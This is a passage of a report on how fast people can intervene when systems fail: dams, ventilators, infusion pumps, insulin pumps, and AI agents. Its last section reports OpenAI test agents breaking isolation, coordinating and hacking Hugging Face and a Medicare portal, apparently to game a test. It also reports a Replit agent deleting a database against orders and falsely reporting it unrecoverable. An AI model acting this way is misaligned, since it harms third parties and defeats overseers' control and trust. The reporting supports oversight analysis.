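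The case study reports that the flow just below the dam rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and the water level from 1.8 to 4 metres. North Shore News' *Spillway gate to remain locked while investigators probe dam tragedy*, which relied on Metro Vancouver's graphs, gives a peak flow of more than 400 cubic metres a second and a rise in water level from below one metre to over four.

Even with the smaller rise, anglers had very little time. If the river rose 2.2 metres between 1:40 and 1:46, it gained about 37 centimetres a minute. An angler standing in half a metre of water would have been in a metre of water, with a much stronger current, less than a minute and a half later. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Dam Failure Case Study*, the surge reached people within minutes and nobody issued a public warning. It swept at least five people downstream. A father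 and son died, and searchers never found the son's body.

Closing the gate could not have saved everyone, because it took 16 minutes and the water reached people within a few. Stopping the gate partway through its opening would have limited the surge, but someone had to notice in time that it had opened too far. None of the accounts gives the time when anyone noticed, though staff were closing the gate by 1:52.

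At Taum Sauk, the operator had hours in which one command would have prevented any harm, but the reading was false and nobody was at the dam. At Cleveland Dam, staff could see or measure the gate's position, but the anglers who needed to move could see only the river. Their first sign of the fault was the rising water, which left even an alert angler only a minute or two to move.

### What the owners changed

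Metro Vancouver locked the gate for a few days after the accident. It then added staff to watch over the reopening and expected to leave the gate fully open through the winter, according to North Shore News' *Metro Vancouver updates investigation of Cleveland Dam tragedy*. With the gate fully open, a programming error can't cause a surge by opening it further. In its preliminary findings, Metro Vancouver also promised more monitoring downstream and said it was exploring whether an improved public warning system was feasible.

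A siren would help only if something triggered it as soon as the gate moved too far. The river was already high at 1:52, when staff began to close the gate, so sounding a siren by hand then would have been too late. A mechanical limit on the gate's speed would be more reliable, because it would work even if nobody noticed the fault. If the same 2.2-metre rise had taken two hours, the river would have risen by less than two centimetres a minute, and most people could have walked out of it.

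The danger to people on the river was already known. *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* cites a fire officer's estimate that crews rescue anglers from the Capilano about 15 times a year, mostly in the autumn salmon season. North Shore Daily Post's *Metro Vancouver failed to act on dam safety report* says that a consultant raised the safety of anglers and paddlers in a 2012 report, and argues that following one of the report's recommendations could have prevented the deaths. That is plausible, but only if the recommendation had led to a warning system or a slower gate.

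In Missouri, the changes on record are mostly to management. The Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure* reports that the state's utility regulator recommended putting one official in charge of safety at all of Ameren's power plants. Ameren appointed a head of dam safety, who introduced surprise inspections. He was one of the people who had received the superintendent's warning in October 2005. FERC's *Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Project P-2277 Dam Breach Incident* states that the agency allowed Ameren to start rebuilding the reservoir in August 2007, subject to conditions.

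Ameren already knew about the bent pipes that surprise inspections might have revealed. Its managers kept the plant running because they thought the temporary fixes were enough. A rule requiring Ameren to keep the water well below the top of the wall until the sensors were repaired would have addressed that decision more directly than inspections.

### Four hours at Risevatnet

On 7 April 2025, intruders broke into the remote-control system of a dam at Lake Risevatnet in western Norway and fully opened a valve. It stayed open for four hours before anyone noticed, but nobody was hurt. Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack* reports that the head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

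That response was far slower than the one at Cleveland Dam, but the valve was too small to cause a flood. WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) gives the extra flow as 497 litres a second, in a riverbed that could carry up to 20,000. About 7,200 cubic metres escaped in four hours, as much extra water as the Cleveland Dam surge carried in 26 seconds at its peak.

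Even with the valve fully open, the river was far below the flow it could carry, so the hackers could not have caused a flood by leaving it open longer. The Washington Times (2025) overstated the danger when it wrote that they had opened the dam's floodgates. The river stayed within its capacity because the valve was small, and the same four-hour delay would have been disastrous at a dam where intruders could open a large gate.

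## Ventilators and infusion pumps that fail in hospitals

If a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs, stops working, a patient who depends on it may have a minute or two, about as long as the anglers below Cleveland Dam had to get out of the rising water. The patient usually can't do anything about it, so somebody else has to notice, reach the bed and take over the breathing by hand. When an infusion pump, which feeds a drug or fluid into a vein at a set rate, fails, staff often have more time because a wrong dose takes a while to build up.

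### How long oxygen lasts without breathing

When breathing stops, the body relies on the oxygen already in the lungs and blood. Staff use a pulse oximeter, a finger clip, to measure *saturation*, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Weingart and Levitan (2012), in *Preoxygenation and Prevention of Desaturation During Emergency Airway Management*, explain that saturation falls steeply once it drops below about 90%. Below 70%, the patient risks an abnormal heart rhythm, brain injury and death.

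An adult's lungs hold about 450 millilitres of oxygen when the person breathes ordinary air, and about 3,000 after a few minutes of pure oxygen. The body uses about 250 millilitres a minute. Dividing gives 1.8 and 12 minutes, but saturation becomes dangerous before the lungs are empty, so the usable times are shorter. Weingart and Levitan collect these estimates:

| Patient | Time after breathing stops | Saturation reached |
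| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy adult, breathing air beforehand | about 1 minute | 88–90% |
| Healthy adult, given oxygen beforehand | about 8 minutes | 88–90% |
| Moderately ill adult, given oxygen | 5 minutes | 90% |
| Obese adult, given oxygen | 2.7 minutes | 90% |
| Critically ill patient | as little as 23 seconds | 85% |

The figures of 5 and 2.7 minutes come from a widely reproduced model that Benumof and colleagues published in 1997. It assumes that the patient breathed nearly pure oxygen for long enough, which often doesn't happen in an emergency. The figure of 23 seconds also comes from a calculation, by Farmery and Roe, who put the same fall at 502 seconds in a healthy adult. Damaged lungs store less oxygen, and a feverish or infected body uses it faster.

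An experiment on pigs that had lost a lot of blood suggests that such short times are realistic. In *Effects of Preoxygenation on Desaturation Time*, the pigs' oxygen saturation fell below 70% about 15 seconds after breathing stopped if they had been breathing air, and after 140 seconds if they had been breathing pure oxygen. The extra oxygen helped a great deal, but it delayed the fall by only about two minutes.

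Hospital records show that staff can have little time to act even when they don't first have to notice a problem. To put a patient on a ventilator, doctors usually stop the patient's breathing with drugs and insert a tube into the windpipe, while the team watches the monitor at the bedside. Gutierrez, Chittal and colleagues (2026) report in *Preoxygenation When Standard Approaches Fail* that oxygen falls dangerously low in 9% to 15% of these procedures in critically ill patients, and that 2% to 3% lead to cardiac arrest.

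A patient who isn't breathing can go much longer without a serious fall in oxygen saturation if oxygen keeps flowing into the airway, because the lungs absorb it even without breathing movements. In the trial *Apnoeic oxygenation in morbid obesity*, 60 of 80 patients went 18 minutes without such a fall. Carbon dioxide still builds up, so oxygen flow alone can't sustain a patient indefinitely. The oxygen also has to come from a separate supply, since a ventilator that shuts down may stop delivering oxygen as well as breaths.

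### When brain damage begins

If the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds, but brain injury takes minutes. It may take longer in choking or drowning, according to *The clinical effects of cerebral near-infrared spectroscopy monitoring (NIRS) versus no monitoring*, because the lungs still hold some oxygen. A ventilator failure is like choking in this respect, because the heart keeps pumping for a while.

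Without blood flow, brain cells run out of energy within one to two minutes according to *The Critical Role of Spreading Depolarizations in Early Brain Injury*, or two to four according to *The neurological phoenix*. They can then no longer maintain the electrical charge across their membranes, and a wave of discharge spreads through the grey matter. This doesn't kill the cells, but the damage is reversible only for a limited time after the wave starts. Pensato, Ospel and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading depolarization*, call the end of this period the "commitment point".

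The time left to restore blood flow varies. *Similarities in the Electrographic Patterns of Delayed Cerebral Infarction and Brain Death* reports that in rats with a blocked brain artery, no cells died in the affected area if blood returned within 15 minutes of the discharge. But such a blockage lets a little blood through, and cells die sooner when there is less. *Mitochondrial Dysfunction and Permeability Transition in Neonatal Brain and Lung Injuries* describes babies whose mothers' hearts stopped before delivery. Of those delivered within 5 minutes, 70% had no neurological damage, compared with 13% of those delivered after 6 to 10 minutes. Other differences between the births may explain part of that gap.

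A critically ill patient who stops breathing may be dangerously short of oxygen within half a minute, and then have perhaps a few minutes before lasting brain damage. The total time is uncertain because it depends on how long the heart keeps beating.

### How quickly nurses reach an alarm

In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) timed nurses' responses to alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each baby had a private room. A camera above the monitor photographed the door every five seconds, and a senior nurse checked the pictures taken around each critical alarm to see whether anyone had come in. The alarms also went to devices that the nurses carried, so they didn't have to be near the room to notice one.

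The cameras captured 5,451 critical alarms from ten babies in about 2,400 hours. A nurse was already in the room for about a third of them. Nurses answered 26% of the rest within 90 seconds, and the median time for those responses was 55 seconds. No nurse was in the room within 90 seconds for nearly half of all the critical alarms.

The researchers didn't time responses beyond 90 seconds, so the published median of 55 seconds covers only the faster ones. The slowest times are unknown, as they are for the drivers who never took over. Our rough guess is a median of about two and a half minutes, assuming that a nurse eventually came to every alarm and that response times varied as much as in the first worked example. Nurses would probably respond faster than that in a real emergency, because they had no reason to go to many of these alarms.

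Even 55 seconds can be too slow for a very premature baby. Joshi and colleagues cite research that linked spells of low oxygen lasting over a minute to death and disability in babies born at 27 weeks or earlier. The low-oxygen alarm had a 10-second delay, so a nurse who took 55 seconds to respond arrived at least 65 seconds after the baby's oxygen saturation fell below the limit.

The odds that nurses answered a ventilator alarm within 90 seconds were about a third of the odds for a low-oxygen alarm. If they answered low-oxygen alarms at the overall rate of 26%, they answered about one ventilator alarm in nine. This result comes from few patients, because only one or two of the babies were on a ventilator through a breathing tube. The nurses also knew about the cameras, which may have made them quicker than usual.

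### Alarms that stop by themselves

Most of these alarms didn't need a nurse. Half the low-oxygen alarms that sounded while the nurse was elsewhere ended within 10 seconds, and three quarters ended within 22. A nurse who waited 22 seconds before setting off would avoid three quarters of the trips but reach every real emergency 22 seconds later.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a newborn unit in Kenya, counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A hospital could prevent those alarms by making the monitor wait 30 seconds before sounding, but that delay may be dangerous for a critically ill adult. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in an American unit ended without anyone silencing them, although staff may have helped some of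 those babies in other ways.

*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that, in intensive care in general, 85% to 99% of alarms are false or unimportant, and a nurse handles 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift. At one minute each, 400 alarms would take 6 hours and 40 minutes for one patient. Nurses therefore have to choose which alarms to answer, even without the kind of alarm flood that a serious fault can cause in a chemical plant.

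It is harder to establish how much false alarms slow the response to real ones. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites earlier work by Harris et al. that found false and nuisance alarms to be a determining factor in response time. But the Dutch nurses said they didn't receive more alarms than they could handle. They checked their handheld devices and considered the baby's history before deciding whether to go. They came faster for unstable babies than for those with chronic illnesses. This looks more like judgment than exhaustion, and it is probably sensible when the danger comes from the patient's illness, but a machine can also fail at a bedside where nurses expect no trouble.

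Training helps only somewhat. In the same study of an alarm manual, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the training and 46.9% afterward. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Otherwise, nurses silenced the alarm, ignored it or came late.

### A ventilator that could stop silently

In March 2022, Philips Respironics began recalling its V60 and V60 Plus ventilators, 56,671 of which were in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, put the recall in its most serious class. FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls All V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators for Power Issue* (2022) reports that a fluctuation in the machine's internal power could restart the backup alarm's controller, which could shut down the whole ventilator without any sound or visible warning. The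 backup alarm was vulnerable to the same fault that stopped the ventilator, much as the Yokohama train's backward-movement detector relied on the same cables as the motors.

By 14 April 2022, the FDA had reports of four injuries and one death. Philips told hospitals to keep using the ventilators, but to connect them to a nurse-call or remote alarm and to monitor patients with a pulse oximeter. It also advised them to install an oxygen monitor and keep another means of ventilation within immediate reach. If a ventilator shut down, staff were to disconnect the patient and start the alternative at once. Eight days later, Philips asked hospitals that couldn't take these precautions to consider whether to keep using the ventilators.

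The simplest alternative is a bag that someone squeezes by hand to force air through a mask or breathing tube. Weingart and Levitan note that a mask usually takes two hands to seal properly, so a second person may have to squeeze the bag. Bags can also be defective. Fierce Biotech reports that after 37 incidents, including two deaths, Vyaire Medical recalled 6.6 million bags because some might deliver too little air or none.

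To estimate roughly how a silent ventilator failure affects a patient, we assume that the patient can't breathe at all, the oximeter's alarm is set at 85% and the monitor waits 10 seconds before sounding it. Weingart and Levitan warn that in a sick patient, a finger reading can lag 30 to 60 seconds behind the oxygen level in blood near the heart. We use 30 seconds throughout. A nurse arrives 55 seconds after the alarm and needs 20 more to disconnect the ventilator and start squeezing a bag.

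| Patient and warning | Saturation reaches 85% | Alarm sounds | Hand ventilation begins | Time below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critically ill, ventilator alarm works | 23 s | 0 s | 75 s | 52 s |
| Critically ill, oximeter alarm only | 23 s | 63 s | 138 s | 115 s |
| Healthy lungs full of oxygen, ventilator alarm works | 502 s | 0 s | 75 s | none |
| Healthy lungs full of oxygen, oximeter alarm only | 502 s | 542 s | 617 s | 115 s |

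A large oxygen reserve gives the second patient more than seven minutes to spare if the ventilator's alarm works. If it doesn't, the reserve keeps the oximeter reading normal while it runs out, and the oximeter's alarm sounds only when most of the available time has gone. Bainbridge described the same effect in automatic controls that compensate for a growing fault. A silent failure is less dangerous for the healthy patient, because saturation would fall more slowly and somebody might walk in during those nine minutes, but an oximeter alone is still a poor way to detect a stopped ventilator.

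Most V60 failures would be less severe than the calculation suggests, because the FDA says the machine is for patients who can breathe on their own. These patients still need help with breathing, but losing it may harm them more slowly.

More recent faults have mostly been less dangerous because the ventilator gives some warning or a person is already present. 24x7 (2026) reports that a manufacturing error can stop the ventilator in some Draeger anaesthesia workstations during a procedure. The screen then displays an error message, and staff, who are normally beside the patient already, can ventilate the patient by hand. In 2025 Hamilton Medical corrected its C6 ventilator because a damaged circuit board could cause a short circuit and interrupt ventilation, according to the FDA. Neither fault had led to a reported injury.

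### Pumps that deliver the wrong dose

Hospitals load infusion pumps with dose limits because a pump can harm a patient while working exactly as someone programmed it. If a nurse enters a rate beyond a "soft" limit, the pump shows a warning, which the nurse can override. In April 2026, ICU Medical began recalling its Plum Solo pump because the pump might not show this warning before it started to deliver. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) attributes the fault to a change in the software's design.

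Suppose a nurse means to enter 5 millilitres an hour but enters 50, and no warning appears. The patient receives an hour's dose every six minutes. The pump does not sound an alarm, because it is delivering the rate that was entered. The first alarm may come only when the bag runs out, which for a 100-millilitre bag would be after two hours instead of 20.

The time available depends on the drug and how much of it the patient can tolerate. Stopping the pump prevents further overdose but doesn't remove the drug already in the body, so the delay before the patient recovers can be longer than the time staff take to notice the failure and act. An opioid overdose may also slow the patient's breathing until lack of oxygen leaves staff much less time.

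Too little of a drug can be as dangerous as too much. In July 2025, the FDA issued an alert about Baxter's Novum IQ pump, which could deliver too little of a drug after a nurse switched it to a higher rate. AONL's *FDA alerts of Baxter infusion pump issue* (2025) gives Baxter's count of 79 serious injuries and two deaths. Nurses often raise a rate because a patient is getting worse. If the patient doesn't improve, the nurse may blame the illness rather than the pump and lose a lot of time on the wrong diagnosis.

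A fault can also disable the controls needed to correct it. A September notice in MedWrench's *FDA Alerts* (2025) describes a software problem that could make the controls of the Plum Duo pump stop responding. The FDA listed over-delivery among the possible consequences, though it knew of no injuries. A nurse can still close a clamp on the tube, but first has to realise that the controls aren't working.

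### What the recall notices leave out

Another of MedWrench's *FDA Alerts* concerns Fresenius Kabi pumps with software faults that could delay or interrupt an infusion. According to the notice, the harm depends partly on how long staff take to identify and resolve the problem. The company had reported two serious injuries, but the notice doesn't give that time for either. The V60 notice doesn't record how long any patient went without ventilation, or who noticed. We therefore can't calculate a margin for any of these patients, whereas investigators could time the Ethiopian Airlines crash and the Yokohama collision to the second.

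The death and injury counts are uncertain. Becker's Hospital Review's *After 65 reported deaths, Philips edits ventilator instructions* reports that the FDA cited 65 deaths and 952 injuries linked to faulty alarms on Philips ventilators, and that Philips replied that it "does not recognize these numbers". Sleep Review later reported FDA figures of eight deaths and 13 injuries for what appears to be the same recall. Deaths are hard to attribute partly because ventilator patients are often very ill. If one dies after a silent failure, staff may not suspect the machine, and if they do, it can be hard to tell whether the patient would have died anyway.

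A report of no injuries is weak evidence that a fault is harmless, and a large number of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients used the device. Better timing data should be possible, since many devices already keep an event log. Matching a pump's log with the patient's monitor would show when the fault began, when the patient's condition changed and when somebody intervened.

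### The patient as the only operator

People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, increasingly use automated insulin delivery. A sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose, and an algorithm adjusts a pump every few minutes, day and night. Too much insulin can lower glucose until the person has a seizure or loses consciousness. If a blocked tube or another problem leaves the person with too little insulin, they can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, over a period of hours.

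*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this system as a worked example of human oversight. The patient usually has to supervise it in real time, though sometimes a parent or school nurse does. The supervisor can check glucose with a finger prick, override a dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians also review the data, but routine reviews happen only about once a quarter, far too rarely to stop an overdose.

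A patient having an insulin overdose gradually loses the ability to respond to it. As an illustration, suppose glucose starts at 120 milligrams per decilitre and falls by 1 a minute, the alarm sounds at 80, and the patient becomes too confused to act at 50. The alarm sounds after 40 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes before the patient is too confused. If sugar takes 15 minutes to work, the patient has to eat some within 15 minutes of the alarm. A patient who is awake should manage this easily, but one who takes 20 minutes to wake up is five minutes too late.

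Some failures would produce no alarm. If the glucose sensor reads too high, the algorithm may give too much insulin, and the low-glucose alarm stays silent because it relies on the same reading. Buncefield's alarms likewise relied on the gauge that stuck. The patient may still notice shaking or sweating, which don't depend on the sensor. However, Gaube and colleagues warn that automation may make users less vigilant or mask their symptoms, and a sleeping patient may not notice them.

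The sensor can also give a falsely low reading when a sleeper lies on it and puts pressure on it, setting off an alarm that wakes someone who is in no danger. Gaube and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the risks of this kind of oversight. A nurse who doubts an alarm can look at the patient, but someone woken at night by a doubtful reading has to get up and prick a finger to check it.

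## AI agents that act outside their instructions, and AI in industrial control

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model like those behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites. It chooses each step based on the results of the previous one, usually without asking a person first. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the company running them took nine days to find out in one case and up to 54 days in another.

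None of the incidents described here is known to have caused physical damage, but their dates show where the time went.

### Nine days and fifty-four days

The two best-documented cases both involved agents that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running internally. One concerned Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and the other concerned the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics from Australia's national health insurance. The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from government documents tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

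| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access began | 11 July | 19 June (18 June in the US) |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | by 12 August |
| Access ended | 13 July | unclear; portal went offline on 15 September |
| OpenAI told the owner | 20 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

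The date on which OpenAI knew of the attack comes from its own account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Their work did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, but they established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

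### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its tests were out of control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Three signs stand out in OpenAI's own timeline.

| Date | What staff noticed | Time before the attack | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
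| About 26 May | An agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 46 days | The leaders handling the July outage did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the agents' activity in a hacking test | 14 days | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and agents had taken control of it | 6 days | They shut the service down, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July |

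OpenAI acted quickly once it understood an alert. Its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Soon after staff began to investigate, they stopped the tests that were running, and on 20 July they blocked that test from running at all. If such a response takes one day, the alert of 27 June left a margin of 13 days. Somebody had noticed the activity on 27 June and traced it to the right test, so the failure was in diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do.

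The events of early July show that a quick stop alone would not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July but restarted the tests before anyone responsible understood what the agents had been doing, and they were back on the internet by 8 July. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight also restored power to a system he had switched off, but he saw the fault return, which confirmed his diagnosis. At OpenAI the problem returned within about a day, but the alert that led to its discovery came 11 days later.

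OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the delay to information the July responders hadn't been given. One team had seen the agents communicating in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the outage. At Fort Totten, the technicians who tested a faulty track circuit likewise never received the report about it.

Stopping the agents for good also took longer than stopping one test. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It stopped all remaining training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Shutting down a model can take longer than switching off a pump because the model may be running in many places, and someone has to find them all.

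### Thirteen hours on a weekend

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator control in under 13 hours. That is fast for a break-in but slow compared with most failures in this report. If an alarm had reached a Hugging Face engineer ten minutes after the first foothold, and the engineer had needed two hours to understand it and cut the agents off, the engineer would have stopped them nearly 11 hours before they could gain administrator control, assuming they needed the full 13 hours.

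The attack began on a Saturday, and the agents gained administrator control on Sunday. Hugging Face wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday at the earliest, but it doesn't give the exact time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should help with the next intrusion, but it might not have prevented all harm in this one, because the agents took their first secrets from Hugging Face's servers on the day they broke in.

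It isn't clear how far people were responsible for ending the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July, and they don't know why. If those runs had finished on their own, the attack would already have been shrinking before the defenders stopped it.

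The agents worked too fast for a person to follow closely. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes the company's reconstruction. That averages one action every 22 seconds, but noze says most of the activity fell on a single day, so the rate that day must have been much higher. The agents also sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or more than nine a minute.

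One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's system because it had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm there. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A supervisor could have stepped in during that time, but only by spotting this exchange among all the others, and nobody at OpenAI yet knew that the agents had resumed communicating.

With two people on every shift around the clock, it might have been possible to read the messages at ten seconds each. Understanding them would have taken far longer. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to analyse and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the attack and says this took hours instead of days. It lost some time at first because commercial AI services could not tell an investigator from an attacker and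 refused to process the attackers' commands. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on some records of the attack, and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those records knowing what they contained, and the exercise doesn't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. It also doesn't show how soon a person would have responded, and on 27 June the test kept running even after an alert had reached the right people.

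### Where 89 days went at the Medicare portal

The Medicare incident was smaller. An agent researching medical spending reached non-public parts of the statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The government called the impact relatively minor.

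| Stage | Duration |
| --- | --- |
| From the access until OpenAI had recorded the incident | up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | at least 29 days |
| Until Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 1½ days |
| Until they took the portal offline | 4 days |

About 94% of the time had passed before Services Australia had any warning. OpenAI found the incident only because it was searching billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never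 have become known without OpenAI's email.

Kwon's new policy seems right for this case. Services Australia checked the weakness itself anyway, in only a few days, including a weekend, so four more weeks of fact-finding at OpenAI gained it little. The warning could also have travelled faster. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs, which security staff checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

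A warning sent sooner after the original access would have let Services Australia close the weakness before anyone with worse intentions used it, but could not have prevented the access itself, which was apparently over within an hour or so. To stop the agent, somebody would have had to notice it during that hour. The portal had refused some of its requests, which might have served as a cue, but public websites refuse requests all the time and an alarm on every refusal would soon become a nuisance.

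Australia's government is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A reporting deadline would shorten the 29 days it took to report the incident, but not the 54 days it took to notice it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 and will monitor the training of new models more closely. This check costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic, a competitor whose agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, told the inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

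### A coding agent that deleted a live database

Some mistakes by agents leave no time to intervene. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin described on social media how a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. A single command can delete a database, usually within seconds, so a person who first sees the command when it runs is too late to stop it.

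The agent reported that the data could not be recovered by a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had accepted the agent's report, he would have lost records that were still recoverable. An operator who asks a failed system to diagnose itself risks relying on the part that has gone wrong, just as the Buncefield supervisors relied on a stuck gauge.

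When a deleted database has a working backup, the loss becomes permanent only once the last copy is gone. The deletion still takes seconds, but operators may have days to notice and act. A backup doesn't help with stolen data, because restoring the database doesn't remove the stolen copy.

### What the 2025 guidance says about AI in control systems

In all these cases the agents acted on computer systems and data. An AI system that controls valves or circuit breakers could cause physical harm. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, Britain and Germany, published advice on such uses, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical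 equipment.

The guidance advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process. It also warns that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change how a plant is controlled, the agencies suggest requiring a person to intervene when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

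Requiring human approval works only if there is time to get it. In the Spanish blackout, if an AI system had recognised the danger at the first large disconnection but had to wait 30 seconds for an operator's approval, it would have acted too late to prevent the second. For events that fast, the guidance's advice on fallback is more useful. It recommends that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that plants set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum level of AI performance. It also recommends that plants plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

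Of these two fallbacks, a conventional controller can take over at once if it is already running and has reliable readings, while a person needs longer to take over manually. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, as Bainbridge warned about ordinary automation. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

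Thresholds catch an AI output that is obviously wrong, but they could miss a series of small mistakes that each stay within the permitted range. The false water levels at Taum Sauk were similarly believable for most of the night. The advice to compare AI output with separate sensors is meant for such cases, but the comparison helps only if the sensors don't share the same fault.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no response times. Its recommendations to owners include testing AI systems for delays before using them, but not comparing the time operators would have to respond to an AI failure with the time they would need. A plant could therefore follow the advice to put a person in the loop without checking that the person can act soon enough.

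### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This requirement is not yet in force. High-risk systems include safety components used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

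Like the agencies' guidance, Article 14 gives no figure in seconds or minutes. A supplier might argue that a stop button satisfies the article even if a failure would be over before anyone could press the button. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to disagree, because oversight with a negative margin has no effect. A stop button is also of limited use when the system has no safe state within reach, as with an aircraft in flight.

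These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as electricity and water supply. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

### Is AI too fast for plant operators?

The agencies' warning that problems can escalate before operators notice is plausible, but they cite no accident or measurement to support it. It is also unclear how often AI controls equipment directly. The agencies list established and potential uses in the same table, without reporting how many plants have adopted any of them. Most of these uses involve advice or analysis, such as spotting early signs of a fault or suggesting a course of action to an operator. Small models in some modern controllers come closest to direct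 control, helping to balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Language models are typically used only in the business offices, where any plant data they process has been exported.

Many of these uses leave people plenty of time to intervene. The guidance gives a fictional example in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the owner may replace a part too early, but an engineer has weeks to question the prediction. An AI system that adjusted the same generator's output every second would leave far less time, even if it used the same data and made mistakes no more often.

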